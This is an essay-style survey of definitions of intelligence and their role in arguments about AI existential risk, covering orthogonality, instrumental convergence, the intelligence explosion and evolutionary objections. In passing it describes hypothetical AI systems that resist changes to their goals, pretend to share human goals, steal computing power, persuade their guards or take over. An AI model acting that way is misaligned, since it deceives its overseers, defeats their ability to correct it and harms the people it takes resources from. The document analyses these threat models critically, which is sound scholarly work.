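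In 2008, Yudkowsky also described evolution as design with zero intelligence. This can't be literally true on his own definition. Natural selection has a great deal of optimisation power and uses finite resources, so dividing the first by the second gives a small but nonzero number.

He had evolution in mind from the beginning. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls developing the idea of an optimisation process by generalising from human intelligence, natural selection and a fictional device that forced a chosen event to happen, from a story he was writing.

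The dispute about evolution depends on putting minds and natural selection on the same scale, as searches for the same kind of thing. Critics treat natural selection as good enough at design that we can learn something from how rarely it produced general intelligence. Defenders reply that it is so slow and wasteful that we can learn little from its record about what engineers can do. Both sides would most like to know how many years of engineering are equivalent to a billion years of natural selection, but we can't work that out from a partial ordering.

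### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and his colleague Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. MIRI treats this as the same idea as optimisation power and adds only the cost in resources. Legg and Hutter went on to give a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

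The symbol π stands for the agent and Υ(π) for its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, something like a game, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The set E contains every such environment that a computer program could produce. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ.

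We imagine the agent playing every computable game and add up its results, giving more weight to simpler games. A game with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program about 1 in a million. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1.

This formula makes breadth precise but leaves out efficiency. An agent that needs a billion years to choose each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly, provided the game pauses until each move is made. The formula grew out of Hutter's work on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that we can compute the score only in the limit, through ever closer approximations, so turning it into a test is not straightforward.

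Legg and Hutter also avoid having to work out a system's goals, because each environment supplies its own rewards. This is convenient for a formal test, but less so for comparing an engineer with natural selection, since we would have to decide what to reward.

They justify the extra weight for simple environments with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on good decisions in many environments, but rejects this justification. The argument does have a gap, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't follow that success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complicated one.

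A further problem is that a program's length depends on the choice of programming language or, more formally, on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the program. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard showed that the measure can be biased unless we restrict the choice of machine.

In an extreme case, suppose we design a machine that produces a game of chess when its program is the single digit 0, and all its other programs begin with 1. Chess then has a weight of one half, and all other environments together have at most one half. A chess program that always wins would score at least as high as an agent that always loses at chess and does everything else perfectly.

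Nobody would choose this machine, but the formula alone doesn't rule it out. Switching from one reference machine to another changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. But that number can be as large as we like, and a difference of only twenty bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks we should measure a system's intelligence by how efficiently it learns, rather than by what it can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can produce almost any level of skill if they supply unlimited training or build in enough knowledge. A strong chess program may therefore have very little intelligence by this measure.

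His definition covers a chosen range of tasks and takes account of three things. Priors are what the system knows before it starts. Experience is what it learns from along the way. Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations it has to handle differ from those it has practised on. If we leave out some technical details, each task contributes

$$\text{value of the skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

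and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. Suppose two systems reach the same level in the same game, starting with one unit of prior knowledge each. If one needs 4 units of experience and the other needs 49, the faster learner scores ten times as high, because we divide by 5 in one case and by 50 in the other. Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter do for complexity, so they are also hard to compute exactly.

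On this definition, generality is a matter of degree. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that a more intelligent system is more general, since it can apply its learning ability to a wider range of skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that our intuitive notion of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

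Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, around his definition. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on basic knowledge such as counting and recognising objects, so that people and machines start from similar priors. ARC-AGI-3, the current version, uses interactive environments where the solver must discover the rules by acting.

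A high score doesn't measure intelligence in Chollet's sense unless we also know how the system got it. Developers can train a model on large numbers of similar puzzles, and his formula is meant to account for that kind of experience.

Chollet and Yudkowsky would disagree about the intelligence of a machine that needed an enormous amount of training to outwit people in every field and could learn nothing more. Chollet would give it a low score because of all that training. Yudkowsky would give it a high score if it could now outwit people using few resources. Yudkowsky's definition is more useful for judging how much harm the machine could do today, and Chollet's for predicting how it would cope with something new.

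### Are humans general?

Each of these definitions needs a range of problems, and no method can do well on all possible problems. Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a coin, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Whatever order you open them in, you will find your first coin in the first box you open in four arrangements, in the second in two and in the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no coins. No strategy does better, because opening a box gives you no information about the others.

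David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that the same is true of search in general. If we average over all possible problems, every method that never tries the same candidate twice does equally well. People call results like this no-free-lunch theorems. Yudkowsky accepted in 2008 that they rule out an intelligence that works in every possible universe, since most possible universes are little more than noise. He thought humans are suited to universes with regular laws, where the processes we have to understand are not too complicated.

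Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans are not general even in a more modest sense. They think we call our abilities general because they are the ones we have. Walking feels easy to us because our ancestors' survival depended on it, and chess feels difficult, although for machines walking is difficult and chess is easy. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good at chess only by comparison with other humans, and none of us can echolocate as bats do. They conclude that humans are specialised creatures who adapt remarkably well, but only within the range of tasks for which we evolved.

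Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had objected in December 2025, with support from Elon Musk, that this line of argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

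This is true, but it is equally true of any brain or computer. For a rule that gives a yes or no answer to every combination of 300 yes-or-no inputs, the full list of answers has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nearly every such rule has no description much shorter than its list, so no brain or computer could store even one typical rule. Missing nearly all of these rules therefore doesn't make humans any more like bees. We also lose little by missing them, because a rule with no short description has no pattern to learn.

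Defenders of the definition can therefore reply that breadth over problems in the actual world is enough. MIRI suggests giving more weight to the goals and environments that matter to us. Science would count for more than abstract art, and success in our solar system for more than success inside a black hole.

Under this definition, solving a problem indirectly also counts. We can't echolocate like bats, but we have built sonar, and people wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. Yudkowsky points out that Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue by kicking it off the table, had the rules allowed it. This would have taken very little optimisation power, but breadth matters in a conflict because a narrow opponent, such as a machine that deals only with chess, can't respond to a move outside its domain. One could object that nobody builds sonar alone, so some of this breadth belongs to human societies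 rather than to individual brains.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a more practical argument for specialisation. If resources are limited, a system that concentrates on predicting protein structures should be better at it than one that also has to fold laundry. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress by targeting protein structure alone, and note that training a system on several tasks can make it worse at some of them.

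They go too far when they dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible on the grounds that no finite system could do well in every computable environment. Legg and Hutter offer a scale, which can be useful even if no system reaches the top. Their formula also gives more weight to simple environments, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem treats all problems equally.

But breadth does trade off against skill, so the most capable systems may be collections of specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend combining specialists where necessary. If the combined system can send each new problem to the right specialist, or train one quickly, it has the breadth that Yudkowsky's definition requires. They would judge such systems by how fast they learn useful tasks, including tasks that humans can't do, but they leave it to others to decide which tasks are useful.

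MIRI's suggestion leaves the same choice of weights open. The choice hardly matters when we compare humans with bees, because humans do better on almost any list of problems. But if one AI is better at chemistry and another at persuasion, which one counts as more intelligent may depend entirely on the weights. In 2008, Hanson doubted that a useful concept of intelligence would extend to such cases. Among people, a single factor explains much of the variation in test results, so it makes sense to call one person more intelligent than another. He saw no comparable factor among the concepts most useful for describing software. If machines' abilities don't rise and fall together, we won't be able to infer what a machine can do from a single measure of its intelligence.

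## How the definition is used in arguments about AI risk

The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity comes from Yudkowsky and from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). People state it in different ways, but it has roughly these steps:

1. Engineers can build machines that have far more optimisation power than humans, in many domains and at a reasonable cost.
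2. A machine with this ability could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Almost any goal gives such a machine a reason to acquire resources and prevent interference (the instrumental convergence thesis).
4. The machine can use its ability to improve itself, so it may pull far ahead of humans in a short time (the intelligence explosion).
5. So a machine with the wrong goals could override human ones.

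The definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation matters at every step of the argument. The machine has more of this ability than we do, and uses it to improve itself. Because it is an ability to reach goals of any kind, it could serve a terrible goal as well as a good one. A system that is good at reaching goals will also find that money and electricity help with most of them.

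In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. They think an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Since the same ability could lead to either outcome, the argument needs separate premises about the AI's goals.

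### Is it true by definition that intelligence brings power?

If intelligence is the ability to steer events, then a more intelligent machine is by definition better at steering them. Nobody can refute this, but we learn nothing about machines from it. If a hospital defines a good surgeon as one whose patients survive, then good surgeons are certain to save lives, but the hospital still has to find out whether high exam marks or steady hands make a surgeon good.

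Engineers have the same problem. They can add processors, memory and training data, and raise a machine's test scores. Whether a machine with better scores would also get its way among people who oppose it is an empirical question. The definition doesn't answer it, so the first step of the argument needs separate evidence.

Yudkowsky would accept much of this. He writes that "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality", criticising people who try to rule out danger by choosing their definitions. For example, one proposed definition of self-improvement requires an isolated system to increase its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, which provably grows only as the logarithm of time. But a machine could design a better chip or steal a bank's money without increasing its Kolmogorov complexity in isolation, so the proof doesn't rule out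 danger.

How we define intelligence can't change whether a machine is dangerous. Whichever definition we use, we still need reasons to think that someone can build a machine able to do the things we fear.

The blogger Alexander Kruel thought that talk of intelligence was hiding a lack of reasons to expect a machine to succeed. In *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), he proposes deleting the word from any sentence that uses it as an explanation. For example, "the AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so conquer the world" becomes "the AI will invent nanotechnology and so conquer the world", with no loss of information. He also suggests replacing "intelligence" with "magic". If the sentence still makes the same prediction, it never explained how the machine would succeed. He would prefer a description of the algorithm.

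A commenter replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start and lazy competitors. Likewise, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons. Both explanations are informative even though they don't describe the cheetah's muscles or Lee's neurons.

Another commenter agreed up to a point but asked how we could recognise intelligence from a distance. If each battle is an even contest, one ordinary general in sixteen will win four in a row. Suppose a brilliant general always wins. If half of all generals are brilliant, a general with four straight victories has about a 94 per cent chance of being brilliant. If only one in a hundred is brilliant, the chance is about 14 per cent. We would need other evidence, such as how he does in war games or whether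 his victories depended on lucky accidents.

The first commenter answered that large gaps are easier to see. A dog can't understand Clausewitz's *On War*, and it would also be terrible at chess and cooking, so it is reasonable to say that dogs lack something general. He expected the pattern to continue above human level, but his opponent suspected that the gains might shrink once a mind had grasped the basics of how the world works.

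Kruel is right that the word "intelligence" can't support a precise forecast, such as that a machine will take over within weeks. But the comparison with the cheetah shows that it can support a judgement about which of two competitors is likely to win. The definition gives only a partial ordering, so it couldn't support much more than that.

### Tools, institutions and access

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, uses "intelligence" for an individual's mental capacities, which leaves open whether intelligence brings power. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she doubts that it brings as much as people assume. Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world, and Grace estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ.

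The usual reply is that humans are too similar for these comparisons to tell us much. Grace answers with chess. On the Elo rating scale, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, and the gap between an amateur and someone making random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range is large even compared with what lies below it. Chess may not be typical, but her example shows that we can't assume all humans are bunched at one point on the scale.

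Her main argument is that humans get their power from working together and from what earlier people discovered. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even though John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, worked on it. If a machine is somewhat smarter than one person, we shouldn't expect it to outdo a hundred thousand.

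A person's power also depends on being employed, having legal rights and getting others to listen. People might deny all of these to machines, and a machine's wages would probably go to its owner. People will also have better tools. An AI that makes pictures on its own initiative would easily have outpaced a human artist in 2015, but might barely have outpaced a human using the AI art tools of late 2022.

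Defenders can reply that a machine with enough optimisation power would get money and allies by itself. Yudkowsky says that better thinking can produce more persuasive arguments, and points out that an AI might steal poorly protected computing power. As with the objection about wealth, the question is then what the machine can do with given resources. But it would be circular to say that a sufficiently powerful optimiser would get access to more resources because getting access is part of being a powerful optimiser. We have to ask whether a particular machine could actually persuade its guards or break into a data centre.

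Grace herself thinks AI systems would probably beat humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating with each other. She also thinks the total amount of machine thinking matters. Systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Her objection is therefore much stronger against arguments about a few moderately superhuman machines than against arguments about a large population of them.

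### Could a very capable machine have any goal?

According to the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit, at least in theory, on what its final goal could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. The standard example is a machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the world.

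Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by describing how to build a machine from two parts. The first answers a purely factual question about how many paperclips would exist after each possible action. The second carries out whichever action gets the highest number. The machine becomes more capable as the first part's answers improve, and this never requires it to have any goal except paperclips. It won't change its goal to helping people, because it ranks that change, like every other action, by the number of paperclips that would result.

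This shows at most that such a machine is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend orthogonality as a theoretical possibility but then treat it as a stronger claim, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair if they offer only orthogonality, because something can be possible but very unlikely.

Yudkowsky also claims that human values are complex. We care about happiness, freedom, beauty, justice and much else, and he sees no reason to think these all reduce to one simple principle. Programmers who told a machine to "just make humans happy" would therefore leave out most of what we want. If so, machines with bad goals are likely, not just possible, at least until someone finds a reliable way to give them good ones.

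Grace doubts that complexity is such an obstacle, because machines can now learn complicated things from examples. A system trained on photographs almost never draws a face without a nose, although nobody has written down what a face looks like. She adds that a machine's values need not match ours exactly, since humans also differ in their values and we don't usually consider this catastrophic. But she accepts that training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to share our goals, and whose real goals could be almost anything.

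### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) think the argument depends on an ambiguity. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, they reduce it to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. In the first, they take it to mean general intelligence like ours, only much more of it, and in the second, instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If they are right, the argument is invalid because its main term changes meaning between the premises.

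They then try using the same meaning of intelligence in both premises. If we choose general intelligence, the machine exceeds us in nearly every kind of thinking, which would include ethics. Humans can examine their goals and sometimes give them up, so we need a reason to believe that a much more intelligent machine wouldn't. If we choose instrumental intelligence, superhuman examples already exist, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, and they are harmless, since a chess program considers only the chessboard.

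To become dangerous, the program would have to look beyond the board and work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of those things wouldn't also think that some things matter more than winning. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to work out what the problem is as the battle changes and may decide to lose the battle to win the war.

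The comparison with the general doesn't fully support the argument, because she gives up an instrumental goal, the battle, for the sake of a goal she keeps, winning the war. The example would need a general who decides that winning the war is wrong.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) uses this distinction between instrumental and final goals to argue that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it sometimes would. But it would need a standard for deciding whether another goal was better, and its only standard is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will nearly always keep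 the one it has.

He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its code. The captor offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser agrees, because changing its goal is now the best way to get paperclips.

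Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Müller and Cannon think a superintelligent Go player should be able to conclude that killing everyone has negative utility. If "utility" means games of Go won, and the killings don't reduce the number of games it wins, this claim is also false, so the machine rejects it despite understanding it.

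This reply assumes that moral words have no meaning independent of the machine's own goals. Häggström admits that it could fail if three things are true: there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. He concedes that if all three are true, a stable final goal of making paperclips is impossible, and his defence was partly circular because it took such goals for granted.

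Even then, humans might not be safe. If the objective moral truth were that pleasure should be maximised, a machine that acted on it might use our atoms to make something that feels more pleasure than we do. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold, and he puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about 10 per cent.

The charge of ambiguity largely fails on Yudkowsky's definition. Efficient cross-domain optimisation is instrumental, because it serves whatever goal the system has, and broad, because it isn't limited to one domain, such as chess. The same notion can therefore appear in both premises. Müller and Cannon do show that a system with such broad intelligence could think about ethics. Whether this would change its goals is a further question, which the definition doesn't settle. They allow that they may be wrong, and they think badly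 designed instrumental AI could do very significant damage either way.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, machines with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Someone who wants to fill space with flourishing civilisations needs matter and energy, as does someone who wants to fill it with two-hundred-metre cheesecakes. Both would do better if they were smarter, and Yudkowsky argues that both would resist changes to their preferences. A machine could therefore harm people without ill will, because it had another use for their atoms.

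Grace objects that having some reason to do something doesn't make it worthwhile. Ruling the universe would probably help her find romance, but it would be an absurdly difficult way to do so. A machine would prefer conquest only if conquest were easy compared with its other options. The strength of instrumental convergence therefore depends on how far the machine's abilities exceed ours.

It also depends on the kind of goal. Long-term plans make sense only for an agent with long-term goals. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for better training. Grace thinks there might be limited demand for machines that plan a century ahead.

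A system can reliably produce a result without looking for new ways to produce it. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It might tidy the house very well without considering whether a larger budget would help. The robot would still score many bits for a tidy house under Yudkowsky's formula, so a high score doesn't show that a system would seize every opportunity to acquire resources. The argument holds only if the machine chooses its actions by their expected results across a wide range of situations.

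Grace then applies the whole argument to companies. They pursue goals that nobody has perfectly aligned with human welfare, they seek power, and they can do things that no individual can. We have problems with them, but we don't generally expect them to exterminate us. Perhaps this is because companies consist of people, or because their departments have conflicting aims. If so, the risk argument should include the premise that machines differ in these respects. One possible difference is that a company cannot redesign its employees' brains, whereas an AI might be able to redesign itself.

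### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

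This argument is open to question, because each improvement might help less than the one before. Yudkowsky calls the crucial quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He illustrates it with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. In a pile of uranium and graphite, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in this way. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

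Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of each return and the delay before it. An AI might wait hours to benefit from rewriting its own software, but years to benefit from a new chip factory.

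Yudkowsky considers three possibilities for AI. In the first, returns fall off quickly. If improvement grows as the base-ten logarithm of the work put in, a thousand units of work bring three units of improvement. Reinvesting those three raises the total only to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. Even millions of machines as clever as von Neumann might then achieve little more than one would.

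In the second scenario, AI joins the human economy and gradually speeds up its growth. No single machine contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Hanson has predicted that such an economy would double somewhere between once a month and once a year, which would be an enormous upheaval but might leave people some time to react. In the third, a machine finds large improvements that it can make at once, without waiting for new factories, and it is far ahead by the time it has used those improvements up.

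Yudkowsky favours the third, partly because of his reading of human evolution. He also argues that people made every past gain from science or farming without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve the intelligence that produced them.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Running the same mind a thousand times faster only gets it to the same conclusions sooner, while a better-designed mind might reach conclusions that the first never would. The paper also considers whether intelligence might have an upper bound.

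### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that there is good reason to expect them to quickly far surpass it. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most accounts of an explosion therefore assume faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

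Bostrom bases such growth on a simple formula:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Here Bostrom uses "optimisation power" to mean the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality, not a quantity measured in bits. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence.

Suppose that design effort grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence, because the machine does the designing. How intelligence grows then depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling one halves the other, the rate of growth is proportional to the square of intelligence. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and intelligence becomes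 infinite after two years. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort only offsets the extra difficulty, and growth is linear.

Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance has been falling. He supposes that computers' capacity doubled every eighteen months, roughly in line with improvements in software and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, while the effort stayed about constant. Thorstad replies that the effort grew. Economists estimate that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. This evidence suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

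He thinks that in most research, the easiest problems get solved first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Putting machines in charge wouldn't change this, because the remaining problems are harder whoever works on them.

Growth can also stall when one part of a process can't be sped up. If a program spends a tenth of its time on such a step, it can never run more than ten times as fast, however much the rest improves. Physical limits matter too, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. A period of rapid growth may also end. In 1960, one model extrapolated the growth of world population and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026, but its growth has been slowing for decades.

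Diminishing returns alone don't rule out rapid progress. Moore's law continued for decades while each doubling became harder, because companies hired more and more researchers. If AI systems can do the research, their owners may be able to add researchers much faster than any university could train them. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already allow for diminishing returns. The remaining dispute is over whether the supply of machine researchers would grow faster than the problems get harder, and whether anything else, such as chip manufacturing, would hold up the research.

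Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Researchers found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

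Whether growth looks linear or exponential in this evidence depends partly on which scale we choose as the measure of intelligence. In chess, every additional 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning. Bits of optimisation power are also a logarithmic scale, so the same applies to them.

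The philosopher David Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion by claiming that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

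Chalmers's claim also depends on a scale that gives "10 per cent more intelligent" a meaning, and defining intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation doesn't provide one. Thorstad is therefore right to demand that defenders say what is supposed to grow a thousandfold and why that growth would give a machine extraordinary powers. Defenders might do better to forecast when a machine could do particular things, such as run a chip company or take over a computer network without help.

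The risk argument can still be made without an intelligence explosion, but it is harder to make. If machines improve slowly, rivals have time to catch up and governments have time to react, so one machine is less likely to gain control of everything. If machines end up less powerful, anyone making the argument has to explain how hacking, money and influence could lead to human extinction. Thorstad points out that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not cause extinction. If the danger is many decades away, today's safety research may not apply to the machines that eventually pose it.

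## The evolutionary objection, premise by premise

The definition can't tell us whether a machine that solves problems better than we do would also get its way. For that we need cases in which general intelligence has competed with other abilities. Evolution offers the longest record of such competition, and the objection draws on it in four premises:

1. General intelligence gives a large advantage in reaching almost any goal.
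2. Many kinds of animal would therefore survive and reproduce better if they had more of it.
3. When a trait helps many kinds of animal and selection can reach it by small improvements, it evolves early and repeatedly, as eyes and flight did.
4. General intelligence evolved late, and perhaps only once.

If all four premises are true, natural selection can't easily reach general intelligence. Anyone who thinks it can has to give up the claim that general intelligence is so advantageous.

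"General intelligence" here has to mean the ability to learn and solve problems in many domains. If it meant efficient cross-domain optimisation, premise 1 would be true by definition, and no fossil evidence could count against it.

Premise 2 assumes that reaching goals leads to offspring. It usually does, because animals want food, safety and mates, but people who use contraception can reach their goals without having children. The premise must also account for the drawbacks of having a brain. Zimmer (2004), in *When It Pays To Be Dumb*, points out that a trait can vanish from a population if its drawbacks are too great. The objection still holds, because an advantage as large as the one assumed in the risk arguments should outweigh the drawbacks in many animals.

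Both sides accept premise 4, at least in outline. *General intelligence*, an explainer written from the side worried about AI, says that we know of only one organism with general intelligence. But it describes this ability as thinking that applies to far more problems than a chimpanzee's does. If we define the ability so that our closest living relatives just miss it, we shouldn't be surprised that few species have it.

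### What each reading would weaken

Premise 1 is false on the usefulness reading. If that reading is right, a machine could be much better than people at learning and reasoning and still not have enough optimisation power to override them. The machine would also have less reason to make itself smarter, since money or better sensors might help it more.

Under the difficulty reading, premise 1 still holds, but the claim that engineers can build such a machine soon is weaker. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people often argue that because evolution produced human intelligence, deliberate engineering should be able to do so more efficiently. One success in nearly four billion years makes that precedent less encouraging, though it still shows that such intelligence is possible. The difficulty reading is less relevant to an intelligence explosion,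 because an ability that is hard to reach can be easy to improve afterwards.

### One species in fifty billion

In *Can SETI Succeed* (1995), Mayr listed eight conditions for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) to succeed, and judged six of them improbable. He thought the least likely was that life elsewhere would evolve towards high intelligence.

He supported this with a rough count. If 30 million species are alive today and a species lasts about 100,000 years on average, perhaps 50 billion have existed since life began. Only one of them founded a civilisation. He admitted that the total was speculative.

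Mayr used both readings. In his article he suggested that high intelligence needs a complex combination of rare, favourable circumstances, which is a claim about difficulty. His answer to Sagan about fungi and plants was a claim about usefulness. Aliens with radio telescopes would be rare on either reading, so he didn't need to choose between them, but anyone who applies his argument to AI does. The argument still circulates, and Heinberg (2025) quotes both of Mayr's explanations in a newsletter.

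Sagan replied that bacteria did evolve smartness, because they are our ancestors. He also thought Mayr was inconsistent about evidence. The only inhabited planet we know of produced a technological species with about five billion years to spare, which is one success in one trial. If we can't generalise from that single example, the figure of one in 50 billion is worthless too.

This is a good answer about aliens, where the question is how often a planet produces intelligence. It is weaker against the usefulness reading, where the question is whether more intelligence would have helped an ordinary animal. Each lineage is then separate evidence, though there are far fewer than 50 billion independent pieces. Two closely related beetles, for example, have nearly the same body and way of life, so what doesn't help one is unlikely to help the other.

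Sagan remarks that we can't tell whether the Aztecs would eventually have built radio telescopes, because Europeans destroyed their civilisation first. A slightly more capable species may likewise eliminate its competitors before they catch up. That could explain why general intelligence appeared only once, but not why it appeared late, since no earlier civilisation existed to prevent it.

Mayr's own history of life also shows that a trait can be useful even if it arose only once. He describes the first cell with a nucleus, about 1.8 billion years ago, as an astonishing, unique event, and every animal, plant and fungus descends from that cell. Premise 3 therefore needs its condition that selection can reach the trait by small improvements.

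### Survival records and specialists

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) makes the most direct recent case for doubting the value of intelligence. It argues that general intelligence has existed for far too short a time to support confident claims about its long-term value, that the longest-surviving lineages lack it, and that mass extinctions do not favour cognitive sophistication. It adds that general intelligence is the only trait that creates existential threats to those that have it. The paper concludes that the value of general intelligence is an open empirical question, and allows that the answer could be positive.

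The short record supports that cautious conclusion, but the survival of simpler lineages adds little support. If general intelligence is less than a million years old, no lineage could have had it for a hundred million years. Almost every lineage lacks it, so the oldest ones would lack it whether or not it was valuable.

The point about existential threats counts against the usefulness reading as it applies to AI. A species that can wipe itself out has great power over the world, even if it uses that power badly. The risk arguments need only the ability to change the world, which is a different kind of success from long survival. The paper itself calls for caution in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because we might owe something to minds that could be conscious.

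In *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, Hoel gives a reason why a general ability might not be an advantage. He asks us to imagine an organism that is fitter in every environment than its current inhabitants. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. No organism could do all of this at once. He thinks the same is true of minds, and that specialists will always beat a generalist at their own tasks.

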